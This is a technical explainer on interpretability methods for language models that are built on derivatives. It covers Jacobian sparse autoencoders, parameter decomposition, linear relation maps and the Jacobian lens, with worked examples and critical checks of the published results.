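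Other researchers look for a few directions instead of thousands of features. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify low-dimensional signals that cause an attention head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space of queries and keys into interpretable parts and measures how much of each attention score those parts leave unexplained.

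Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms fully. By December 2026, it had shifted its focus to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

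## Sparse decompositions trained on derivatives

The feature graphs in the previous section use derivatives to find connections between the features of already trained autoencoders or transcoders, whose training does not limit the number of connections. The methods in this section use derivatives during training, either to favour features with few connections or to decide which parts of the weights an input needs.

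### Sparse latents with dense connections

Ordinary SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from a few active latents. It ignores what the next layer does with those latents. Suppose a layer simply copies a pair of numbers, and an SAE on its input has one latent for each number. An SAE on the output could use the same two directions, or two directions turned by 45 degrees. For the activation $(3,1)$, the unturned directions give latents of 3 and 1, and the turned ones give 2.83 and 1.41. Both SAEs have two active latents and reconstruct the output perfectly, but their Jacobians from input latents to output latents are

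$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.71&0.71\\0.71&-0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the unturned directions, each output latent depends on one input latent. With the turned ones, each depends on both.

If 32 latents are active on each side of a layer, a single token can have 1,024 connections between them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that there is no reason to expect SAE latents to have sparse connections just because they are rarely active. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, compare this to reading a program, where a function with five arguments is far easier to understand than one with 32,000.

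They solve this by adding the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries to the training loss. In the example, these sum to 2 for the unturned directions and 2.83 for the turned ones, so the penalty favours the sparse connections. A penalty on squared entries wouldn't distinguish the two, because the squares sum to 2 in both cases.

### Two autoencoders around an MLP

A Jacobian SAE (JSAE) is a pair of SAEs that train together, one on the input $x$ of an MLP and one on its output $y=f(x)$. Each SAE keeps its $k$ largest latents at every token and sets the others to zero, an operation written $\tau_k$. With $e$ for an encoder and $d$ for a decoder, the function from the input latents $s_x$ to the output latents $s_y$ is

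$$f_s=e_y\circ f\circ d_x\circ\tau_k.$$

From right to left, this function selects the $k$ largest input latents, decodes them into an MLP input, runs the MLP and encodes the result. If $J$ is the Jacobian of $f_s$, and $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ are the two reconstructions, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\text{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\text{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|.$$

The loss needs no penalty on the latents themselves because $\tau_k$ already limits how many are active. Setting $\lambda=0$ trains two independent standard SAEs.

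After every training step, Farnik and colleagues rescale the decoder vectors to length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by changing the scale of the latents without removing any connections. They also feed the MLP its real input during training. An earlier version fed the MLP the input SAE's reconstruction, so the output SAE's training data shifted whenever the input SAE changed, and training became unstable.

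With about 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has roughly a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. Selecting $k$ latents on each side makes almost all of them zero. An inactive output latent stays at zero under small changes, so its row is zero. The $\tau_k$ at the start of $f_s$ leaves $s_x$ unchanged, because only $k$ input latents are nonzero, but it makes the derivative with respect to every inactive input latent zero, so those columns are zero too. At most $k^2$ entries remain. For $k=32$ that is 1,024, about a millionth of the full matrix.

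Automatic differentiation would still take $k$ backward passes per token, so Farnik and colleagues derived the entries by hand. Write the MLP as

$$z=W_1\hat x+b_1,\qquad y=W_2\,\phi(z)+b_2.$$

Let $v_j$ be the decoder vector of an active input latent and $u_i$ the encoder vector of an active output latent. Raising the input latent by a small amount moves $\hat x$ along $v_j$ and therefore $z$ along $W_1v_j$. Each neuron $\ell$ multiplies its share of this change by its slope $\phi'(z_\ell)$. The matrix $W_2$ carries the result to $y$, and the output latent changes by the dot product with $u_i$. Altogether,

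$$J_{ij}=\sum_\ell (u_i^\top W_2)_\ell\;\phi'(z_\ell)\;(W_1v_j)_\ell.$$

If the rows of $U$ are the active encoder vectors and the columns of $V$ are the active decoder vectors, the whole $k\times k$ block is

$$J=U\,W_2\,\Phi\,W_1\,V,\qquad \Phi=\text{diag}(\phi'(z)).$$

Since $\Phi$ is diagonal, this takes only three full matrix multiplications.

The sum over neurons also shows why an entry can be close to zero. The output latent may not read from the neurons that the input latent drives, in which case larger changes to the input latent have no effect either. The neurons may also be on a flat part of their activation function, or their contributions may cancel. In these two cases, a larger change can still have an effect.

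Farnik and colleagues timed ten training runs each for a pair of JSAEs and a single standard SAE on Pythia-70M. The pair took 72 minutes on average and the standard SAE took 33. Two standard SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the Jacobian penalty adds only about 9% to training time.

### What the penalty achieved

The experiments covered MLPs in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Raising $\lambda$ made the Jacobian sparser but worsened the reconstructions, almost entirely those of the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues chose $\lambda=0.5$ for Pythia-410M, and the best value for Pythia-70M was about 1. At these settings, large Jacobian entries were much rarer than with standard SAEs, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions harmed its predictions only slightly more. Above $\lambda=1$, all the quality measures got worse.

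They measured sparsity by counting entries above small thresholds such as 0.01. This count would also fall if every entry shrank by half, so they compared several norms of the Jacobian as well. The $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms depend on many entries, while $L_4$ and higher norms depend mainly on the few largest. Uniform shrinkage would lower all of them by the same factor. They found that the entries did shrink slightly, but that most of the drop in the count came from a real increase in sparsity.

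The latents were about as interpretable as those of standard SAEs in a test where one language model writes an explanation of a latent and another uses the explanation to judge whether the latent is active on highlighted words. Pairs of latents were harder to interpret than single ones. In one strongly connected pair, both latents are active on words like "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" of a contraction. The MLP seems to be passing a feature on here, and the example shows little about how the MLP computes anything new. Farnik and colleagues call interpreting pairs subtle and leave it for later work. There is therefore good evidence that JSAEs make connections sparser, but not yet that they make computations easier to understand.

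As a control, they replaced the model's weights with random ones and trained the SAEs again. This check is useful because Heap and colleagues had found that standard SAEs get roughly equal interpretability scores on trained and random transformers. For both kinds of SAE, the Jacobians were much sparser in the trained model, and the penalty improved sparsity more there than in the random model. JSAEs therefore seem to detect structure that comes from learning. Part of the difference could still come from scale, because the comparison again counts entries above fixed thresholds, and a random MLP may amplify its inputs more or less than a trained one.

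### Changing one latent

A sparse Jacobian implies sparse computation only if latents with a small slope also have little effect when they change a lot. Farnik and colleagues tested this on 10 million pairs of active latents in layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They lowered the input latent by 1, a large change given the median value of 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs, the output latent changed almost exactly as much as the Jacobian predicted.

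They also traced how each output latent responds as one input latent varies from 0 to at least 5. Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were zero up to a threshold and straight beyond it, and 2% had another shape. Straight lines were more common with JSAEs than with standard SAEs. These results fit the earlier finding that linear estimates are accurate for short displacements, since one latent out of 32 usually makes up only a small part of the MLP's input.

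But the 97.7% figure weights every pair equally, and most pairs in a sparse Jacobian are easy to predict because they have almost no connection. In a sample from Pythia-70M, 2.1% of pairs had a slope near zero but a large response. With 1,024 pairs per token, that is about 22 missed connections, which is many for a graph that is supposed to have few.

Most of these failures occur because the output latent drops out of the top $k$. Suppose $k=1$ and two output latents have values of 3 and 2.9 before the selection, so only the first is active. If lowering an input latent by 1 reduces the first value to 2.8, the selection sets that latent to 0 and the second becomes active at 2.9. The Jacobian predicts changes of −0.2 and 0, but the actual changes are −3 and 2.9.

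The test includes only pairs in which both latents are already active, so it can't detect errors for latents that switch on. Patching depends heavily on such latents. Replacing "John" with "Mary" probably turns off many latents and turns on others, and the Jacobian on the original prompt is zero for all the ones that turn on.

It also leaves out joint changes. Suppose an output is $\text{ReLU}(s_1+s_2-4)$ and both latents are at 2.5, so the output is 1. Lowering either latent by 1 reduces the output by 1, as the slope predicts. Lowering both by 1 also reduces it by only 1, although the slopes predict a fall of 2. Even if every curve for a single latent were straight over the tested range, the function of all 32 latents could be far from linear.

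JSAEs also work only within one MLP, so they don't show how attention moves features between positions. The experiments used GPT-2-style MLPs, while most recent models have gated ones. Farnik and colleagues expect extending JSAEs to gated MLPs to be fairly easy, and the derivative of a gated product $g(p)\,q$ is simple, with one term containing $g'(p)\,q$ and one containing $g(p)$. But an input latent that affects both $p$ and $q$ appears in both factors of the product, so the near-linearity of ungated MLPs may not carry over.

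### SCALAR: removing the weak connections

Another way to test a sparse Jacobian is to delete connections and run the model. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) did this in a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They ranked the connections between two SAEs by integrated gradients, kept the $n$ strongest, and recomputed each output latent from only the input latents still connected to it. They measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and modified models. The SCALAR score is the area under the curve of this divergence as $n$ grows, so lower is better. This test removes many inputs at once, unlike a test that changes one latent.

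The table gives the scores for the MLP in each layer, in units of 100,000.

| Layer | Standard SAEs | JSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.555 | 0.419 |
| 2 | 1.569 | 1.416 |
| 3 | 1.347 | 1.536 |
| Sum | 3.481 | 3.440 |

JSAEs did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues report a total improvement of 8.54%, but these sums differ by only 1.2%, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores. The comparison also favours JSAEs, because the researchers used this same score to choose the penalty for each layer. They suspect they may have missed the best values of $\lambda$, especially in layer 0.

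The score combines the loss from deleting connections with the loss from imperfect reconstruction. When Fillingham and colleagues instead measured the divergence from the model with both SAEs in place, which largely removes the reconstruction error, JSAEs beat standard SAEs in three of the four layers for some values of $\lambda$. In layer 2, the strongest penalty lowered this new score from 1.03 to 0.10 but raised the original score from 1.57 to 4.03. Deleting connections does less damage when the SAEs pass on less information, so the lower score is only partly an improvement.

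Fillingham and colleagues also extended the closed form to include the residual connection around the MLP and an elementwise normalization before it. If $H$ is the diagonal matrix of that normalization's slopes, the Jacobian becomes

$$J=U\,(I+W_2\,\Phi\,W_1\,H)\,V.$$

To get a diagonal $H$, they replaced layer normalization with DynamicTanh, which applies a scaled tanh to each entry separately. They considered the Jacobian of layer normalization too large to compute during training, but this problem seems avoidable. Apart from subtracting the mean and rescaling, this Jacobian is $(I-uu^\top)/r$, as derived earlier, so one can multiply it by $k$ decoder vectors without writing out the matrix.

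Attention is harder because each position depends on all earlier ones. With 32 active latents at each of 1,024 positions, a prompt would have over 500 million pairs of latents. For whole transformer blocks, Fillingham and colleagues instead proposed Staircase SAEs, which use no derivatives in training. The SAE at each layer reuses the latents of all earlier layers and adds some of its own, so a feature that passes through unchanged can keep the same latent. Across transformer blocks, these SAEs scored 63% lower than standard SAEs relative to the number of possible connections, but 29% higher in absolute terms. The relative figure looks better because their larger dictionaries allow many more connections.

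### Splitting the weights

Even a perfect JSAE describes an MLP by the features on either side of it, not by the weights that turn one set of features into the other. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. Braun and colleagues treat all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta$ and look for components $P_c$ that sum to $\theta$, such that any one input needs only a few of them. A component can span several layers. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), repeats three steps:

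1. Run the network and use backward passes to get the gradient of each output with respect to the weights.
2. Use these gradients to estimate how important each component is for this input. For a single output $f$, the linear estimate of the effect of removing $P_c$ is $-\nabla_\theta f\cdot P_c$.
3. Add up only the $k$ most important components, run the network with the resulting weights, and adjust the components so that its output moves closer to the original.

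For example, let $f=3x_1+2x_2$ and split the weights $(3,2)$ into $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. For the input $(1,0)$, the gradient with respect to the weights is $(1,0)$, so the importance is 3 for $(3,0)$ and 0 for $(0,2)$. With $k=1$, the method keeps $(3,0)$, and the output is still 3.

Other terms in the loss make the components sum to $\theta$ and favour simple components, which involve few layers and have low rank. The sum requirement also avoids a problem that transcoders have. When a layer only applies a linear map, a larger transcoder can divide it into more and more specialized features. Weight components can't multiply in this way because they would no longer add up to the original weights.

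Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compressed 40 features into 10 dimensions, so the correct decomposition had one component per feature. The components APD found pointed in nearly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6% too short. In another network, 50 neurons computed 100 functions, and APD found a component for each function. APD often needed extensive tuning to find the right solution, and it required too much computation to use on anything larger than toy models.

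### Random ablations in place of gradients

Errors in linear estimates can be more harmful in APD than in attribution patching, where they only distort the estimated effects of components that already exist. If APD selects the wrong component for an input, it then trains that component to perform the right component's function. Braun and colleagues suggested that inaccurate attributions might be one reason APD was so fragile. They mentioned saturated softmaxes as a known cause of such errors, and integrated gradients or learned masks as possible remedies.

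Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) abandoned gradient attributions in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, partly because they considered them often poor approximations of causal importance. They also identified other problems with APD. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend strongly on $k$, which is rarely known in advance. APD also trains only the selected components on each input, and its penalty on complex components makes the weights too small.

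Their new method changed all of this at once, so its success doesn't show how much harm the gradients had done. The networks they compared have no attention, so softmax saturation can't have been the cause there. APD's clearest error was splitting an output matrix that works as a single unit into 100 components, which they blame on a badly chosen $k$.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, $W\approx\sum_c p_cq_c^\top$, which take far less memory. For each piece, a small network reads how strongly the current activation lies along $q_c$ and predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

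$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with $g_c=1$ always keeps its full weight, one with $g_c=0.95$ can lose up to 5%, and one with $g_c=0$ can lose any amount. The loss compares the network's output under these random weights with the original output, and a penalty pushes every $g_c$ towards zero. A piece can therefore keep a low importance only if the network works without it.

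Because the random numbers weaken many pieces at once, SPD can also detect two pieces that back each other up, like the inputs of the OR gate described earlier. Sometimes both pieces are weakened heavily in the same run, which changes the output, and the loss then pushes up their predicted importance. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore note that a piece can be important by their definition even if self-repair would preserve the output without it.

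On the network with 40 features, SPD's pieces were within 1% of the right length on average. SPD also succeeded on two kinds of network where APD had failed or struggled, one with an extra identity matrix in the middle and one that spreads its computation over three layers. Results on the multilayer networks still varied with the random seed.

Bushnaq and Sharkey had also worked with Brianna Chrisman on local loss landscape decomposition. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it as a method that looks for sparsely active directions in the weights by reconstructing each example's gradient instead of the weights themselves.

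Random ablations rarely test the most damaging combinations of pieces. If any of ten pieces can do the job of the others and each has $g_c=0$, the chance that all ten fall below a tenth of their weight in the same run is one in ten billion. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the combination that most damages the output and train against it. They applied this method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, far larger than the toy models in the APD and SPD papers. It achieved a better balance between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders under standard training objectives, and the researchers edited some of the pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. They no longer use gradient attributions to identify the pieces, but still use them to trace how the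 pieces interact.

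## Averaging Jacobians over many prompts: the Jacobian lens

A Jacobian SAE computes a new Jacobian at every token, and Golden's detached Jacobian holds for only one prompt. Averaging Jacobians over many prompts gives a single matrix per layer that one can apply to any activation. This matrix can show which words an activation usually makes a model more likely to produce, though it isn't exact for any particular prompt.

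### Linear maps for relations

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used averaged Jacobians to study how models recall facts. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its activation at "Davis" already carries many facts about the musician by the middle layers. Later layers turn one of them into the next word, "trumpet". Let $s$ be that activation and $F(s)$ the final-layer state from which the model predicts the next word. For each relation, such as the instrument a person plays, they computed the first-order Taylor approximation of $F$ at eight subjects $s_i$ and averaged the results:

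$$F(s)\approx Ws+b,\qquad W=\text{mean}_i\,J_i,\qquad b=\text{mean}_i\,[F(s_i)-J_is_i].$$

They then checked how often this map and the full model gave the same top word for new subjects. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the average agreement over 47 relations was 43%. Multiplying $W$ by a constant $\beta=2.25$ raised it to 59%. The constant $b$ alone gave 17%.

The factor helps because $W$ underestimates how much $F$ changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues report the size of this gap for four relations, where the real change was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as $W$ predicted. They attribute the gap to layer normalization, which doesn't pass on changes in an activation's scale. The plateaus described earlier may also contribute, because every $J_i$ is computed at a real activation, and outputs change slowly near real activations.

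Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain how too small a slope leads to wrong answers. They apply $\beta$ to everything that depends on the subject, so the estimate becomes

$$\text{mean}_i\,F(s_i)+\beta\,\text{mean}_i\,[J_i(s-s_i)].$$

The first term is the same for every subject. Suppose that, for capital cities, it gives "London" a score of 5 and "Paris" a score of 3, and that the second term for France adds 0 to "London" and 1.5 to "Paris" when $\beta=1$. "London" then scores higher, by 5 to 4.5, but doubling $\beta$ to 2 puts "Paris" ahead by 6 to 5.

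Some relations have no good linear map. In OLMo-3-7B, the map's prediction matched the model's 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father. In GPT-J, no linear method exceeded 6% for a company's chief executive, although the model correctly named dozens of them. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that such relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

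They also inverted the maps to edit facts. To change the final state from $o$ to $o'$, they moved the subject's activation by $W^\dagger(o'-o)$, where $W^\dagger$ is a low-rank inverse of $W$. This produced the intended answer in 81% of trials on average. $W$ is too small, so its inverse makes the displacement too long. They left out the correction because longer displacements worked better, so the edits are good evidence that the maps' directions are right, but not their scale.

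### From one relation to the whole vocabulary

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged Jacobians over ordinary text instead of prompts about one relation. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

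Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final residual stream at the same or a later position $t'$. The average includes later positions because an activation can affect the model's output several tokens later.

They estimated $J_\ell$ on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. Each prompt takes one backward pass per entry of the final residual stream. A pass starts from the sum of that entry over all positions, so it gives each activation's total effect on its own position and all later ones. *REVEAL* (2026) and Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, accordingly define the lens with a sum over later positions. For prompts of 128 tokens, the sum is 64.5 times the average over all pairs of positions. This constant doesn't affect the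 results, because the readout normalizes the vector:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The output is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Apart from the factor that normalization applies to every token, the score of token $w$ is the dot product of $h_\ell$ with

$$v_w=J_\ell^\top\Gamma\,u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix and $\Gamma$ contains the learned constants of the final normalization, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it. These $v_w$ are the J-lens vectors. Each one is the average gradient of a token's score, with the final normalization factor frozen.

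The J-lens is therefore gradient-times-input with a gradient taken from other prompts. The score $v_w\cdot h_\ell$ estimates how much setting the activation to zero would lower the logit of token $w$ in a typical context. It doesn't predict the model's output because the lens omits the constant term of the Taylor approximation, as Rohweder and colleagues point out.

The entity lens is a more specialized version that averages Jacobians over the prompt "{} is known for", filled in with entities of one type. It multiplies the average Jacobian by either an entity's activation or the difference between that activation and those of other entities. For a French person, subtracting a Spanish person's activation raises the score of "French", while subtracting another French person's lowers it. As in attribution patching, the displacement determines which effect the score estimates.

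The entity lens also helps explain why some relations have good linear maps. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the rank the lens gave the model's answer predicted how well a relation map would work, with a rank correlation of 0.74, even though the lens used no information about the relation. Relation maps seem to work mainly when the subject's activation already promotes the answer, even when the relation isn't specified. One exception is the map for a name's gender, which worked better than the lens predicted, probably because there were only two possible answers.

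### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The J-lens becomes the logit lens if we replace $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. The logit lens therefore assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. This is a reasonable approximation near the output, where the remaining layers barely change the representation. The tuned lens instead uses an affine map for each layer, trained so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

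Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, logit lens and tuned lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model had to work out that a question was about Mars before it could answer "red". The J-lens's top-ranked word was "color" in earlier layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but meaningless fragments before that. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, which hid the intermediate step.

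They repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts, where each prompt had a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these words most reliably in all six sets, though it was only slightly better than the logit lens in two of them. The tuned lens did worst on this test but was the best at predicting the model's next token, where the J-lens was worst. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction given by either of the other lenses.

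These differences come from how each map is obtained. The tuned lens is trained to predict the answer, so it can use any correlation that helps, even if later layers have yet to compute that answer. In early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's linear part was close to the identity, and its advantage in prediction came almost entirely from its constant term, which is the same for every input. The Jacobian lens instead averages derivatives, which measure only the effect of changing the activation.

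### J-space

A ranked list of words can be repetitive because the J-lens vectors for related words point in similar directions. The J-lens vectors also outnumber the entries in an activation, so one can usually write any activation as a combination of them if any number of them can be used.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all vectors that are non-negative combinations of at most $k$ J-lens vectors, with $k$ usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space part is the nearest vector in this set. They approximate it with gradient pursuit, which repeatedly adds the J-lens vector that best matches what remains of the activation and then adjusts the coefficients. (Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" for the arrangement of the J-lens vectors themselves.)

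For example, suppose there are three J-lens vectors, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and $k=1$. The activation $(3,4)$ has scores of 3, 4 and 5, so all three words rank fairly high. But the activation equals $5\times(0.6,0.8)$, so its J-space decomposition contains only the third word. The nearest allowed vector to the activation $(4,-3)$ is $4\times(1,0)$, which leaves a remainder of $(0,-3)$. The J-space part accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of this activation's squared length.

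In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors typically improved the reconstruction of an activation by more than random directions did. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions did.

That percentage depends on the coordinates in which the model represents its activations. Suppose we multiply the second entry of every activation by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10, so the model still computes the same function. The activation $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,10)$, while the J-lens vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,0.1)$, because gradients scale in the opposite direction. Their dot product is 2 in both cases, so the readout is unchanged. But the share of the activation that the J-lens vector explains falls from 100% to 4%.

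Murphy and Brostow derive the general rule that a change of coordinates preserves the products of J-lens vectors with displacements, but doesn't always preserve the angles between J-lens vectors. A model's own coordinates aren't entirely arbitrary, since normalization measures length in them. Still, a small share of variance is weak evidence that the J-space has a small role in the computation.

### Swapping concepts

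A more direct test is to change an activation along J-lens vectors and run the rest of the model. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they exchanged the chosen item with another. If $V$ is the matrix with the two items' J-lens vectors as columns, the coordinates of the activation are $c=V^\dagger h$, and the swap is

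$$h'=h+V(c'-c),$$

where $c'$ contains the same two numbers in the opposite order. The part of $h$ perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. After one such swap, the model named rugby instead of soccer. Over 14 categories, the new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. It had never been in the top ten before the swap.

They also tested concept vectors obtained without the J-lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder.

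| Direction used for the swap | Median share of the concept vector's variance | New item in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

When they prevented later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

The researchers scaled all the changes to the same length before the swaps. In the original concept vector, the J-space part is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that the J-space part has a much larger effect than the remainder when both have the same length, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its original length.

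The 88% result is evidence that the average effect of tiny changes on other text gives a useful direction for a large change on a new prompt. Part of this success is expected, because a J-lens vector is defined to raise the score of a particular word, and the task was to say that word. Swaps of intermediate concepts are a stricter test because the correct answer is a different word from the one swapped in. In all three Claude models tested, these swaps changed the answer substantially more often with J-lens vectors than with logit or tuned lens vectors.

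### Early layers and frozen attention

In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain little that the model could put into words or whether the linear approximation fails there.

One of their experiments suggests why it might fail. They blended the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and followed the activation through the layers. In early layers, the activation moved gradually as the blend changed. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other as the blend changed, as in the plateau experiments described earlier. A Jacobian from an early layer to the output has to pass through this switch, and the derivatives on either side of it are nearly zero, whereas a Jacobian from a later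 layer starts after the switch.

The results depended little on other choices in the method. Gurnee and colleagues tried measuring effects on only the current position or only later ones, taking the median instead of the mean, and stopping one layer before the end (their default for Sonnet 4.5). They also froze attention weights by blocking the gradient through queries and keys. All these variants worked about equally well for finding intermediate words, and freezing attention sometimes increased the effect of removing those words. Changes in attention may affect the output differently from one prompt to the next, adding mostly noise to the average. The number of prompts also mattered little, since ten were enough to beat both older lenses.

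### What an average derivative measures

Unlike integrated gradients, the J-lens averages derivatives over scattered activations instead of along a path, so the fundamental theorem of calculus doesn't apply.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the result as an approximation to the best linear fit. They treat the average of the present and future final states as a function $f(h)$ of the activation $h$. If $h$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the slope that minimizes the mean squared error of a linear prediction is

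$$W^*=\text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

To relate this to derivatives, let $p$ be the probability density of $h$ and integrate by parts. If $f(h)\,p(h)$ vanishes far from the origin,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\right]=\int\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\,p\,dh=-\int f_i\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_j}\,dh=-\mathbb{E}\left[f_i\,\frac{\partial\ln p}{\partial h_j}\right].$$

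For a Gaussian distribution, the gradient of $\ln p$ is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this gives the Stein identity,

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top\big]\Sigma^{-1}=W^*.$$

For Gaussian inputs, the average derivative is therefore exactly the least-squares slope, however curved $f$ is. For other distributions, write the gradient of $\ln p$ as $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)+r(h)$, where $r$ is the departure from the Gaussian form. The two slopes then differ by

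$$W^*-\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(h)-\mathbb{E}f)\,r(h)^\top\big].$$

This bias can be large even for a single number:

| Distribution of the input | Function | Average derivative | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1 | $x^3$ | 3 | 3 |
| Laplace (heavier tails), mean 0, variance 1 | $x^3$ | 3 | 6 |
| Half very close to −6, half very close to 6 | sigmoid | 0.0025 | 0.083 |

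In the last row, the inputs lie on the two flat parts of the sigmoid, so the average derivative gives a difference between the groups that is 34 times too small. This is an extreme form of the underestimation that Hernandez and colleagues corrected with $\beta$.

Even the best linear fit leaves an error if $f$ is curved. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both this error and the bias shrank as the starting layer got closer to the output, which is consistent with the weak early readouts. Their formula for the total error adds the squared error of the best fit to $\|B\|_F^2$, where $B=W^*-\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]$. These terms should not be added directly, because the first is a squared error in the output and the second is a squared difference between slopes. The correct bias term is $\text{tr}(B\Sigma B^\top)$, which accounts for how much the activations vary in each direction. Because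 the formula uses the wrong term, the reported match between predicted and measured total error is hard to interpret.

The interpretation also requires the output to depend on $h$ alone. In a transformer, it also depends on activations at other positions, which are correlated with $h$. Suppose $y=x+2z$, where $z$ equals $x$ plus independent noise. If we change $x$ while holding $z$ fixed, the slope is 1. A regression of $y$ on $x$ gives a slope of 3, because $x$ also predicts $z$. The two slopes differ even if all the variables are Gaussian.

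The difference between using derivatives and using statistical estimates may matter in practice. To handle words of several tokens, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens, which uses a statistical estimate instead of derivatives. It averages the activations just before a word, subtracts the average for other words and multiplies the result by the inverse covariance matrix. Under the Stein identity's assumptions, this should approximate the J-lens. The two lenses performed about equally well overall on single-token words, but the template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

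### When the average resembles none of its parts

Activations in transformers are far from Gaussian. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the argument from the Stein identity for this reason, pointing out that a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They add that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians in it. For example,

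$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix on the left passes on one direction and blocks the other, but their average treats every direction equally.

They checked this in four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, computing 768 Jacobians in each, from a middle layer to the last. The singular values of the average matrix were unlike those of the individual matrices. These Jacobians measured only the effect on the next position, whereas the J-lens also includes the effect on the same position. The residual connection adds the identity to every same-position Jacobian, so the matrices that the J-lens averages may have more in common.

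The Jacobians in the average also differ greatly in size. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size. Many of the large effects are on the same or a nearby position. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or respond to many earlier ones. When they built a lens for Qwen3-8B from only the 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians, the intermediate word appeared among the top ten tokens at 22.1 combinations of layer and position on average, up from 18.7. Keeping only 1% reduced the number to 16.5. This count doesn't penalize irrelevant words in the top ten, so it only partly measures the improvement.

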